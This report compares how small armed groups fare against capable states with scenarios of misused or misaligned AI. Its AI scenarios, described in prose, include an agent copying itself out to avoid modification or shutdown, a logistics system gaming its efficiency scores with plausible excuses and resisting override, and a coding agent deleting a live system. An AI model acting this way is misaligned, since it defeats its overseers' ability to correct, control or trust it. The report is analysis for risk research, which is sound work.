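# What a small adversary with modest resources can achieve against a capable state, and what that implies for misaligned or misused AI

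## The question, the terms and the kinds of evidence

Asymmetric conflict is conflict between sides with very unequal material resources. In its best-known form, an armed group fights a state, and historians, political scientists and military researchers have documented extensively how such groups start, fight and end. Their work has become relevant to the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because, in many scenarios of AI risk, an AI system, or a few people using one, begins with few resources and acts against a government that has an army, a police force and working control of its territory. What can a small adversary achieve from that position, and how much of the answer carries over from people to AI?

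A *capable state* here means one that can tax, police, gather intelligence and repair damage across its whole territory. This restriction matters because most political violence happens in states that lack these abilities. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite recent editions of the Global Terrorism Index, in which roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 percent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. Attacks there are some five to six times deadlier than in peaceful countries. The paper also cites statistical work which found that terrorist groups not only weaken states but also survive more easily in weak ones. A country at war can still be capable, so being in conflict is only a rough sign of a weak state. But a group's success against a government that has lost half its provinces is poor evidence of what the same group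 could do to France or Japan.

The *weak actor* is the side with far fewer material resources. *Insurgency* is an armed campaign by a non-state group to control territory or replace a government. *Terrorism* is violence by a non-state group, usually against civilians, that is meant to influence an audience beyond the victims. Scholars and governments dispute the definition of terrorism, but in this report it means a method, which many insurgents use in their campaigns. A *threat model* is a stated account of who might attack, with what means, by what steps and to what effect.

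### What an adversary might achieve

The last part of a threat model, the effect, is where arguments most often go wrong, since "achieve" can mean at least five things.

- **Disruption** is damage or delay imposed on a society, whether or not the government changes anything it does.
- **Killing** is self-explanatory, though its scale varies enormously.
- **A policy concession** is a change in what the government does. *Coercion* means getting one by harm or the threat of harm.
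- **Control of territory** means governing a place in the state's stead, which takes people on the spot, day after day, to collect taxes and enforce rules.
- **Replacing the government** requires, on top of that, that officials and soldiers start obeying someone new.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A group that can black out a city for a day has shown that it can cause disruption, but the blackout may not persuade a minister to give in, and may even make the minister less willing to do so. A threat model that begins with an attack on a power station and ends with a fallen government should therefore explain the steps in between.

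An AI system might also pursue none of the five. It might simply keep running and gather resources, and do harm along the way.

### Misused AI, misaligned AI and two adversary profiles

*Misused AI* is an AI system that people direct to cause harm. *Misaligned AI* is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious use from what it calls loss of control by the threat actor. In malicious use this is a person using AI as a tool, while in loss of control it is the AI system itself, so far as that term applies. The paper uses phrases such as "pursues goals" and "evades detection" as convenient shorthand, and does not claim that an AI system has intentions as people do.

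How the historical record applies depends on whether an AI system is misused or misaligned. With misuse, the adversary is still a human group with human needs and fears, so history applies directly, though it is unclear how much a better tool changes. With a misaligned system, the adversary itself is different. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Someone might set an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, to work on a harmful task and then lose control of it. The result would be a *rogue AI agent*, meaning an agent that operates outside the control of any person or organisation.

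Bollinger and colleagues describe two AI adversaries in detail using the Diamond Model, a template from computer security that characterises an intruder by its identity and intent, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims.

Their "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, money, labour or energy in ways that cause significant harm. In their scenario, an agent inside a leading laboratory copies itself to outside computers before an evaluation that might lead researchers to modify it or shut it down. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The agent has no enemy, but the laboratory, the cloud companies and eventually the public suffer because they stand between it and the resources.

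In the other profile, "institutional compromise", the system exceeds its remit without escaping, using access the institution gave it. A defence ministry gives a logistics system access to its inventories, procurement and budgets. The system reroutes supplies to improve its efficiency scores, offers plausible reasons when anyone asks, and over six months becomes hard to override because staff have built their routines around it. When fighting starts, forward positions run short of supplies.

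According to the paper, written in June 2026, institutional compromise needs no capability that AI systems lack today, whereas the power-seeking agent needs some that systems had not yet fully demonstrated. The paper's small example of institutional compromise is a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

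Only the power-seeking agent looks much like an insurgent. The system that exceeds its remit looks more like a disloyal or careless employee, and research on such employees is the better guide to it. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that some of organisations' methods for managing human insiders also work on AI.

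Bollinger and colleagues constructed both profiles from a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists, and wrote that there was not yet a confirmed real case to check them against. Some real cases have occurred since. The essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. An agent breaks out when it leaves the environment its operators set up to contain it. Both have happened, and Sourbut's running example is the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. After a full escape, nobody could simply switch the agent off. In insider infiltration, an AI system would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. These last two types remain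 hypothetical, but Sourbut thinks both may be near.

The incidents so far also include attempts to use people. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (August 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading models under test engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". Among other things, they tried to trick humans into putting malicious code into an open-source software project. This shows what the models will attempt, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could achieve against a state that was looking for them.

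How close an agent is to full escape depends in part on how long it can work unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Bollinger and colleagues put it at over four hours on well-defined software tasks in early 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it more than triples within a year, so any figure is soon out of date. METR, the testing organisation that devised the measure, has more recently reported rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. However, performance on software tasks is a poor guide to whether an agent could hire a stranger and keep that stranger's loyalty. Long operations are also much less likely to succeed than single tasks. If an operation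 requires ten tasks in a row, with a 50% chance of success and only one try at each, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Those odds matter when a first failure would bring the police, but not when the agent can retry freely.

### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues give a simple way to keep such considerations apart. For catastrophic terrorism they write

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

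where the attempt rate is how often non-state actors attempt a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the amount of harm if it does. The formula is standard in risk assessment, and its use is mostly negative, in that it stops a change in one term from passing for a change in the whole. Some invented numbers make the point.

| | Attempts per year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
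|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few practised groups | 10 | 20% | 50 | 100 |
| Many novices | 100 | 2% | 50 | 100 |
| Many novices with good help | 100 | 10% | 50 | 500 |

Between the first row and the second, attempts rise tenfold and the success rate falls tenfold, so expected harm stays the same. Evidence that AI "lowers the barrier" to an attack is therefore not enough to show that harm will rise. People who attempt an attack only because the barrier is lower may be less able than those who would have tried anyway, and expected harm rises only if attempts grow by a larger factor than the success rate falls. The state also has more failures to learn from in the second row, with 98 a year compared with eight in the first.

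Cheap attempts are nonetheless the main reason to think AI could change the total. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares two ways of looking for a mathematical breakthrough. A team of half a dozen experts might cost a million dollars for each promising long shot, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices it makes sense to use the agents even if each try has only a tiny fraction of the human team's odds. The argument applies to problems where checking an answer is inexpensive and failures have no consequences. Mathematics on one's own computer meets the second condition, but acts against a state seldom do, because a failed attempt can leave evidence and put the target on guard. In a long campaign, a higher attempt rate can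 therefore lower the success rate, although the formula treats its terms as independent.

Severity needs care for a different reason. Harm from attacks tends to follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which rare events are so large that they account for much of the total. Suppose that 99 attacks kill one person each and the hundredth kills a thousand. The typical attack kills one person, but the average is about eleven, and the largest attack accounts for 91 percent of the deaths. Putting the typical figure into the formula would therefore understate the expected harm by a factor of about eleven.

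Kempkey and colleagues assess how AI could change each term. Where AI helps with planning attacks, they call a near-term rise in attempts and in success "a realistic possibility" and a rise in severity unlikely, since someone must still obtain materials, build a weapon and deliver it. They think that as AI agents improve, higher attempt and success rates are likely and greater severity is a realistic possibility. They warn that these judgements cover only the direction of change, and that "likely" does not indicate its size. The judgements also all depend on non-state groups getting hold of sufficiently capable systems.

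The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a related formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. It is better at isolating the defender's weaknesses, which a success rate combines with the attacker's skill. Neither formula suits all five kinds of achievement. Deaths and days of disruption add up across attacks, but a concession or a change of government results from a whole campaign and does not grow in proportion to the number of attacks.

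### Carrying findings over from people to AI

The transfer test for a historical finding is to ask what caused it in human groups and whether that cause is present for an AI agent. Kempkey and colleagues note that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population tend to avoid indiscriminate mass killing, because it would alienate the people who give them recruits, resources and legitimacy. An AI agent does not depend on a community in this way, so we can't expect the same restraint from it. They also observe that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to catastrophic attacks, and that materials, organisation and execution have stopped groups too. The need for materials is a physical obstacle, so an AI agent faces it as well, and may find it harder to overcome.

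Five differences between an AI agent and an armed group do most of the work in the test.

An AI agent can be copied. A human group that loses its best organiser may need years to replace that person, but an agent whose files exist in several places loses little when one copy stops. More computing power also allows more copies to run. However, identical copies share the same faults, so what defeats one may defeat all of them.

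**It has no body.** For physical work, such as carrying a parcel, guarding a building or standing at a roadblock, it needs machines it can control or *human proxies*, people who act for an adversary, knowingly or not, because of pay, belief or fear. Proxies create a *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone to act as you want when you cannot fully observe them and their aims differ from yours. Rebel commanders have the same problem, but they can meet their proxies in person.

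**It has no population behind it.** Sympathisers feed, hide and warn insurgents. An agent starts without that help and, as the example of mass killing shows, without the restraint that comes with it.

States rely heavily on the threat of punishment, but the threats they have used, prison and death, have no direct equivalent for an AI. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid them, and that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. However, Bollinger and colleagues' power-seeking agent acts as it does in order to stay in operation, which gives it something to lose. Whether a state could use that is uncertain, especially if other copies would survive the one it threatened.

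**It depends on computing hardware.** An agent stops when its machine does, and every machine sits somewhere, draws power and usually belongs to someone. Agents built on the most capable models depend mostly on a small number of cloud providers. Human groups, such as guerrillas living in a forest, have no weakness quite like this dependence. Expense is not a great obstacle, since Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the output of a highly active agent costs around $75 a day, which almost any adversary could afford.

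Some of these differences would make an AI agent a stronger insurgent and others a weaker one. The overall effect cannot be settled in advance, so the test has to be applied to each finding separately.

### Missing cases, and what the human record can decide

The historical record leaves out some cases, and these tend to differ from the ones it includes. The resulting error is called *selection bias*. Suppose that 100 groups take up arms, that police break up 70 of them within weeks, before any researcher has noticed them, and that nine of the remaining 30 win. The dataset would show a success rate of 30 percent, when the true rate is 9 percent. People who read only about famous cases will get a similarly inflated impression, because groups that are arrested early rarely have their histories written. The accuracy of a *base rate*, meaning how often an outcome occurred among comparable past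 cases, therefore depends on which cases were recorded.

Evidence about AI has the same problem in other forms. Tests show how models behave under conditions that a tester chose, and incident reports cover what a company noticed and decided to disclose. Bollinger and colleagues emphasise a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, and the monthly count rose almost fivefold over the period. The project establishes that the behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but because people post the conversations that surprised them, it cannot establish how common the behaviour is. The rise may reflect more use and more posting as well as worse behaviour.

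Even a complete record of human groups would have limits as evidence. If 60 comparable groups had all tried something and failed, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 5 percent, by the usual statistical standard. At 5 percent, an adversary able to make 60 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Copies of one AI agent would probably repeat one another's mistakes, so their attempts would not be independent and the real figure would be lower. Still, a run of human failures can look conclusive even when a persistent adversary has a substantial chance of success. A record without disasters may also reflect the effort spent preventing them more than a low underlying risk. Kempkey and colleagues make this point about the Cold War, in which no proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They attribute that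 to management of the risk, which stayed high throughout and was sometimes only barely contained.

The human record can show which threat models need further justification. If every group that tried a certain route failed for a reason that applies equally to software, anyone who proposes that route for an AI agent has to explain what would be different this time. Where groups failed because of hunger, fear or a quarrel between commanders, the record is much weaker evidence about AI. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not so far appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. They added that this might reflect only the state of the technology, not any deep constraint on the resources needed to cause harm at scale.

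## How often armed groups win against states

Weak sides lose most wars, but they win more often than the gap in resources would suggest, and more often than they used to. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) provides the standard count of wars in which one side was far more powerful than the other, drawn from a widely used catalogue, the Correlates of War data set. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title extends the count to 2003. Weak sides won 28.5 percent of 200 such wars. Their share was 11.8 percent in 1800–1849, 20.5 percent in 1850–1899, 34.9 percent in 1900–1949 and 51.2 percent in 1950–1999.

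The last figure is not evidence that a small adversary has even odds against a state, mostly because of which wars it covers and who fought them.

### What counts as weak, and as winning

Arreguín-Toft measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure because powerful states have commitments elsewhere, and calls a war asymmetric if the halved figure is at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and armed forces of 2.5 million, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and armed forces of 256,000, so the ratio after halving was about 50 to 1.

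Because the measure is a product, the threshold is lower than it sounds. A state with a little over three times its enemy's population and three times its soldiers already qualifies as the strong side. The ratio is far higher when the enemy is a clandestine group. If 200 fighters with 10,000 sympathisers took on a country of 60 million with 150,000 soldiers, it would be more than two million to one. Such contests hardly enter the data, because a conflict counts as a war only if it causes an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, and 200 people could not keep up fighting on that scale.

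The coding of outcomes also makes the weak side look more successful than it was. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, as losses for the strong side. "Weak" is also relative to the opposing coalition, so the list counts Israel's 1967 victory over its Arab neighbours as a win for the weak side. That fits the definition but doesn't help estimate an insurgent cell's chances.

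### Matching and opposing strategies

Arreguín-Toft explains weak-side victories by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and so its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, which inflicts losses while avoiding pitched battle. The strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly through violence against civilians.

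When both sides choose the same kind of strategy, nothing reduces the strong side's advantage, so it should win quickly. When the strategies differ, the war lasts longer. Delay hurts the strong side more, because its leaders have promised an easy victory and must either escalate or look incompetent, while the public or rival members of the elite press for an end. The results fit this pattern. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars with matching strategies, which lasted 2.7 years on average. Weak sides won 63 percent of the wars with opposing strategies, which lasted 4.9 years on average. In Vietnam, by Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had beaten the North militarily by 1969, but the war went on for four more years until public opinion at home forced a withdrawal.

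Arreguín-Toft was arguing against Andrew Mack's 1975 view that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake than guerrillas, who are fighting to survive. He objects that great powers often convince themselves a distant war is vital. He adds that if the gap in power is the same, unequal stakes cannot explain why weak sides win more often than they did in 1850. He keeps Mack's idea of political pressure at home but argues that it matters only when victory is delayed.

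The association between strategy and outcome in Arreguín-Toft's cases is statistically significant, but the weak side's 63 percent success rate in wars of opposing strategies comes from only 22 wars, of which it won 14. The theory is weaker still as an explanation of the long-term trend. Opposing strategies rose from 5.9 percent of wars in the first half-century to 22.2 percent in the last. If weak sides had won each type of war at its average rate throughout, that shift would have raised their overall share of wins from about 26 percent to about 33 percent. The actual rise was nearly 40 percentage points. Arreguín-Toft coded the strategies in 19 of the wars begun since 1950 that the strong side failed to win. Twelve of these were wars of matching strategies, which the strong side should win according to his theory. The coding is also debatable in places. His text treats Vietnam as a war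 of opposing strategies, but his list of cases has it as one of matching strategies.

### Wars the strong side could leave

The European empires also broke up after 1950. Arreguín-Toft lists 23 wars begun since then that the strong side did not win. Eight were colonial wars, such as those in Algeria and Mozambique. Three were foreign interventions, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet one in Afghanistan. Six were between states. In the other six, rebels fought a government on what it regarded as its own soil.

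In 11 of the 17 wars that were not between states, the strong side could go home. France, for example, survived as a state after giving up Algeria in 1962. A government besieged in its own capital cannot withdraw, and its leaders can expect exile, prison or death if they lose, so the inequality of stakes that Mack described disappears or even reverses. The line between home and abroad is partly political, though. France left Algeria even though French law treated it as part of France and about a million settlers lived there.

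Arreguín-Toft concedes that colonial wars may be a special case but argues that they still need explaining, because the stronger side should have won those too. This is a fair reply when testing a general theory of power, but it doesn't help in estimating how often attacks on a capable state at home succeed, because so many of the weaker side's victories came in colonial wars.

The six wars at home were in Cuba, South Vietnam before American ground troops arrived, Eritrea (then part of Ethiopia), Sri Lanka, the former Yugoslavia and Chechnya. Two of the results did not last. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and Russia retook Chechnya in a second war that began in 1999. In the Yugoslav case, Serbian rebels were fighting a newly formed state.

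Cuba is the strongest case for taking small groups seriously. Fidel Castro landed there in December 1956 with a party of 82, including himself, and lost most of them within days, yet he entered Havana a little over two years later. By then he had a base in the mountains and allies in the cities, and the army of the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, had largely stopped fighting. The United States, which had armed Batista, had suspended weapons shipments in 1958. The case shows that a group's starting size doesn't firmly limit what it can become, but it isn't evidence that the group could have won at that size.

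*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) offers a rival explanation for states' declining success. Using data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, it attributes the decline mainly to mechanisation after the First World War. Nineteenth-century soldiers moved on foot and took their supplies from the surrounding country, so they had to deal with the people who lived there. A modern army that travels in vehicles and is supplied from the rear has less contact with local people. It therefore learns less about who is an insurgent and tends to reward and punish the wrong people. As a closer test, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–2004 and found that the one with more soldiers on foot gathered information better than the heavily mechanised one. They also found that states lost more often when they were occupiers and when the insurgents had outside support.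 The effects of mechanisation and occupation are hard to separate, since many of the most mechanised armies of the twentieth century were fighting abroad, but both explanations concern an army's relationship with the local population.

### What terrorist groups have obtained

Most armed groups never fight a war large enough to enter these data sets, so the record of terrorist groups is closer to the case of a small adversary. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) compared the 42 stated policy objectives of all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what the groups achieved. He counted an objective as a success if the group had achieved it fully or partly, and credited terrorism even where something else, such as a peace process, might have been the cause. Three objectives, or 7 percent, counted as successes. Including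 cases of "limited success", which he had counted as neither successes nor failures, raises the figure to 17 percent. Economic sanctions, which few people regard as powerful, succeed about 34 percent of the time by the leading estimate he cites.

Groups seeking territory or the departure of a foreign army succeeded in three of eight cases, while those seeking to transform or destroy the target state's political system failed in all 22.

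Abrahms thinks the choice of target mattered more. All three successes were by groups that mainly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats, which he calls guerrilla groups, and none were by groups that mainly attacked civilians. He draws his explanation from social psychology experiments, which suggest that people infer someone's intentions from the consequences of their actions. He argues that when a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever the group says it wants, and the government then has little reason to bargain with it.

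This finding rests on small numbers. In his table, groups that attacked mainly military targets pursued 14 of the 42 objectives and achieved three, all by just two organisations. Hezbollah drove out international peacekeepers in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000. The Tamil Tigers gained control of parts of Sri Lanka but later lost it. The two lasting successes both involved foreign forces leaving Lebanon, so the target-choice result is hard to tell apart from the pattern in Arreguín-Toft's colonial wars.

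In a later study with a larger sample, *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), Abrahms found that 37 of 124 campaigns by militant groups, about 30 percent, had forced a government to comply at least partly with at least one demand. This is a much lower bar than achieving a main objective, and the sample included guerrilla campaigns. Attacking civilians was still the strongest predictor of failure after he controlled for the group's strength, the government's strength and the size of the demand. The book chapter *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited* examines the favourite examples of those who argue that terrorism works: the Irgun in Palestine, the African National Congress and Hezbollah. It argues that all three mainly attacked military and other government targets rather than civilians.

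Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compares rebels who used terrorism with rebels who did not, in full-scale civil wars active between 1989 and 2004. Lists of terrorist groups lack such a comparison group. The rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win outright and less likely to reach a negotiated settlement. Their wars also lasted longer, which Fortna takes to suggest that terrorism may help an organisation survive while harming its cause. The causation could run partly the other way, if rebels turn to terrorism because they are losing.

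### Disputes about what success means

Results such as Abrahms's depend on whose aims the researcher measures and how strictly. Robert Pape, who studied suicide attacks from 1980 to 2003, reported a success rate of about half. He counted any significant policy change by the target state as a success, including Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994. Abrahms replies that the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent during the same period, which left the groups, if anything, further from their goal. The review chapter *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports political scientist Peter Krause's conclusion that the debate never really took place. When researchers apply the same standard to comparable cases, most of the disagreement disappears and terrorism looks like a poor political strategy.

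A more interesting challenge accepts that the groups fail and asks who else might gain. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, treat a terrorist organisation as the agent of people who fund, hide and honour it but want something more moderate. In their game-theoretic model the government sets a policy, the supporters decide how much help to give, and the group then decides whether to attack. They assume that a group without support will stay quiet, which they write as

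c > P(0) × x / (1 − δ)

Here c is the group's cost of attacking, P(0) is its chance of winning without support, and x is the value it gets in each period from replacing the government's preferred policy with its own. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the group gives to the next period relative to the present one, so dividing x by 1 − δ gives the total benefit over all future periods. If victory is worth 100 in total and the chance of winning is 1 percent, the group attacks only if the cost is below 1. Supporters can make an attack more worthwhile by improving the group's odds and rewarding its fighters. The government may foresee this and give the supporters enough of what they want to end their support.

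Coe and colleagues find this pattern in the histories of Hamas and the Provisional IRA, which most scholars count as failures. At times the targeted governments made concessions that satisfied many of the groups' supporters but did not meet the groups' own aims, and support and violence both fell afterwards. Abrahms had considered this objection in 2006 and dismissed it because, he argued, terrorists usually share moderates' goals and differ from them in their faith in violence. Coe and colleagues have better evidence on these two cases because they examined what supporters wanted separately from what the groups demanded. However, they do not argue that the concessions were worth what supporters suffered to get them.

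Armed groups that fall short of their main objective can still make smaller gains. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, used monthly data on African civil wars and found that rebels who attacked civilians more were more likely to be invited to negotiate, and obtained more concessions in the months that followed. Most studies would miss these gains because they look only at final outcomes. But in Audrey Kurth Cronin's study of 457 groups, which *The effectiveness of terrorism* summarises, fewer than 18 percent negotiated at all, and only about a third of the talks produced an agreement.

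The same review contains evidence that attacks can move public opinion in either direction, which complicates Abrahms's psychological mechanism. In Israel, attacks around elections have tended to raise support for the right. But one study found that attacks in a voter's own area increased support for territorial concessions, up to a level of violence that was rarely reached. Even so, supporting concessions over contested land is very different from being willing to hand over the state.

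Some groups want attention, recruits or simply to survive. Abrahms left attention out of his 2006 test and accepts that terrorism attracts it. Eighteen months after Palestinian militants killed eleven Israeli Olympians at Munich in 1972, the United Nations General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to address it. Krause argued in 2013 that organisational goals like these deserve equal weight, and that terrorist groups may fail because they are small, whatever tactics they use. Abrahms (2013) replied that several studies had controlled for membership, age and outside support without changing the result. He also doubted that terrorism builds organisations, since groups that use it tend to have few members. The longer wars that Fortna found are some evidence against him on survival, if not on recruitment.

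### Numbers of people

Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth's 2020 update, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the record to 2019 and found 51 and 26 percent. Both rates had recently fallen sharply, with fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 percent of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

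Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 150,000 more active members than the average violent one. A crowd that large includes relatives and neighbours of soldiers and civil servants, which makes those soldiers and officials reluctant to carry out orders. Critics object that people may choose peaceful protest where the regime is already weak. The original study still found an advantage after controlling for regime type and state strength, though such controls rarely settle the question. Violent campaigns large enough to enter the data had tens of thousands of members on average, so their 26 percent success rate also describes mass movements.

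### Kabul and Damascus

Two insurgent victories since that update may seem to contradict it. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, nine days after taking their first provincial capital. In Syria, a coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive on 27 November 2024 and had reached Damascus by 8 December.

The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper. Foreign donors paid for about three-quarters of its public spending, and American contractors kept its aircraft flying. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave in a deal with the Taliban, negotiated without the Afghan government, and the contractors left along with the troops. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later judged the decision to withdraw to be the single most important factor in the army's collapse.

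Bashar al-Assad had survived more than a decade of civil war with the help of Russian aircraft, Iranian money and militias, and Hezbollah fighters. By late 2024, Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, and Iran could not make up the difference. Assad's patrons did not send enough help, although none had formally withdrawn as the United States had from Afghanistan, and his underpaid conscripts went home.

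Neither government met the definition of a capable state, since each had lost control of large parts of its territory years before. The winners were not small either. The Taliban had tens of thousands of fighters, governed much of the countryside and could retreat to Pakistan. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had run an administration in Idlib for about seven years, with its own taxes and police, and Turkish troops stationed there helped protect the province from attack. The final campaigns took days because soldiers stopped fighting once they expected everyone else to stop, and they expected that largely because their government's patron had gone.

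### Narrowing the base rate

One can estimate the chance that a small group with no territory and no foreign patron will defeat a capable state at home by starting with all asymmetric wars and removing the cases that differ in some important way. The counts after the first row come from Arreguín-Toft's 2001 list of cases, sorted by kind of war.

| Cases | Number | Weak side's successes |
|---|---|---|
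| All asymmetric wars, 1800–2003 | 200 | 28.5% |
| Wars begun since 1950 with a known outcome | 44 | 23 (52%) |
| Of these, rebels against a government at home | about 14 | 6 (43%) |
| The same wars, counting only lasting victories | about 14 | 3 (21%) |
| The same wars, counting only rebels without territory | 0 | no evidence |

The "about" is there because annexed regions such as Tibet could go in either column. The three lasting victories are Cuba, Eritrea and South Vietnam, and North Vietnam's regular army completed the last of these in 1975. The final row matters most. Every group in these wars had its own territory to fight from, so the success rate for groups without territory is unknown, rather than zero, and can't be estimated from data on wars.

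Three large studies covered in *The effectiveness of terrorism* found that between 7 and 13 percent of terrorist groups achieve some or all of their aims. Selection bias affects this figure in both directions. To use another invented number, if early arrests keep seven in ten groups out of the data, a success rate of 10 percent falls to 3 percent once those groups are counted. Some lists also omit winners. Abrahms's 28 groups were all still active after 2001, so his list leaves out any movement that had already won and become a government.

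A rate of a few percent is still too high for a small group fighting a capable state, because "some or all of their aims" includes modest concessions and larger groups do better than small ones. In Abrahms's data, none of the 22 cases in which a group sought to overthrow a state's political system succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 percent, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The other evidence strengthens it, because nearly all the victories recorded elsewhere involved a foreign power that left, a state that had already lost control of its provinces, or a rebel army with land and allies.

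### Which causes are present for an AI agent

Many of the weaker side's victories happened because the stronger side could give up and go home, as the Americans did in Vietnam. A government can't withdraw from its own country. This limit depends on the state's situation rather than the kind of adversary, so it also applies to AI agents. Anyone who expects an AI agent to outlast a capable state in the same way needs to explain where the state would withdraw to.

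Time favours software in one respect, since an agent needs no food and doesn't tire. But guerrillas benefited from delay because their enemy lost soldiers and money every month, and an agent that only hides on rented computers causes very small losses. Waiting helps it survive, which may be its only goal. If it starts doing damage to increase those losses, it gives the authorities more to find. Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrilla warfare also needs a sanctuary and a supportive population. Computers in an uncooperative country might serve as the sanctuary, but an agent has no obvious substitute for the population, or for the crowds in Chenoweth's campaigns, whose effect depended on soldiers recognising people they knew.

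Abrahms's mechanism also operates on the state's side, through what a frightened public infers about its attacker. It would probably be stronger against an AI agent. People who already suspect that a rogue system wants to destroy them would be unlikely to see an attack on civilians as a bid for limited concessions, and a government would have little idea how to check whether the system would keep a bargain. The route that Coe and colleagues describe would also be unavailable, because a misaligned agent has no moderate supporters for the government to win over. That route remains available with misused AI, because the people behind the system may need a community's support.

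Their inequality also implies a difference in the other direction. A human group without support stays quiet because its members would lose so much by attacking that a tiny chance of victory isn't worth it. An agent that risks only one replaceable copy has a very low c, and might act on odds that no human group would accept. This would lead to more attempts, but each would be no more likely to succeed.

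Lyall and Wilson's finding applies poorly to AI because it concerns what soldiers learn from villagers. Most of the information that would expose an AI agent is held by cloud companies, banks and the people it hires.

The collapses in Kabul and Damascus suggest one way a capable state might become weaker. Both armies depended on support that others could withdraw, and the Afghan air force began to fail when the contractors who maintained it left. A ministry that runs its supplies through an AI system, like the one in Bollinger and colleagues' scenario of institutional compromise, creates a similar dependence. If the system stops doing what the ministry wants, the ministry may be less capable than it looks, even if it still has all its soldiers and territory.

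## Surviving the start and gathering resources

An armed group must survive its first months before it can outlast a state, and researchers' lists of wars and campaigns omit many of the groups that collapsed early. In the introduction to *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis (2020) explains that new rebel groups usually form in secret, in remote parts of weak states, so most studies of how conflicts begin rely on data that miss the start of the violence. According to a scholarly review of the book, she found that the only way to trace the early failures is to read local news closely and interview people who lived nearby.

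Lewis's research summary *Initiating Insurgency*, on Uganda between 1986 and 2006, counts an armed group as viable if it keeps a base inside the country for three months with at least 100 troops. Many groups never meet even this low standard. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that Lewis identified 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and that only 32 percent of them appear in the standard data set on armed conflict, which includes a conflict only once fighting has killed at least 25 people in a year. Some of the missing groups may have survived for a while without reaching that death toll, and others ended before they could reach it.

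Lewis argues that a new group's survival depends mainly on information. The group is so small that a few arrests could finish it, and the people most likely to notice it are its neighbours. If they keep quiet, the government may not learn of the group in time to crush it. Rebels therefore tend to start in their home regions, usually among people of their own ethnic group, where they have better information than the state does. Lewis argues that rumours travel better among people who are already connected, and that early rumours shape what villagers believe about the rebels. She takes no position on whether ethnic loyalty makes villagers help.

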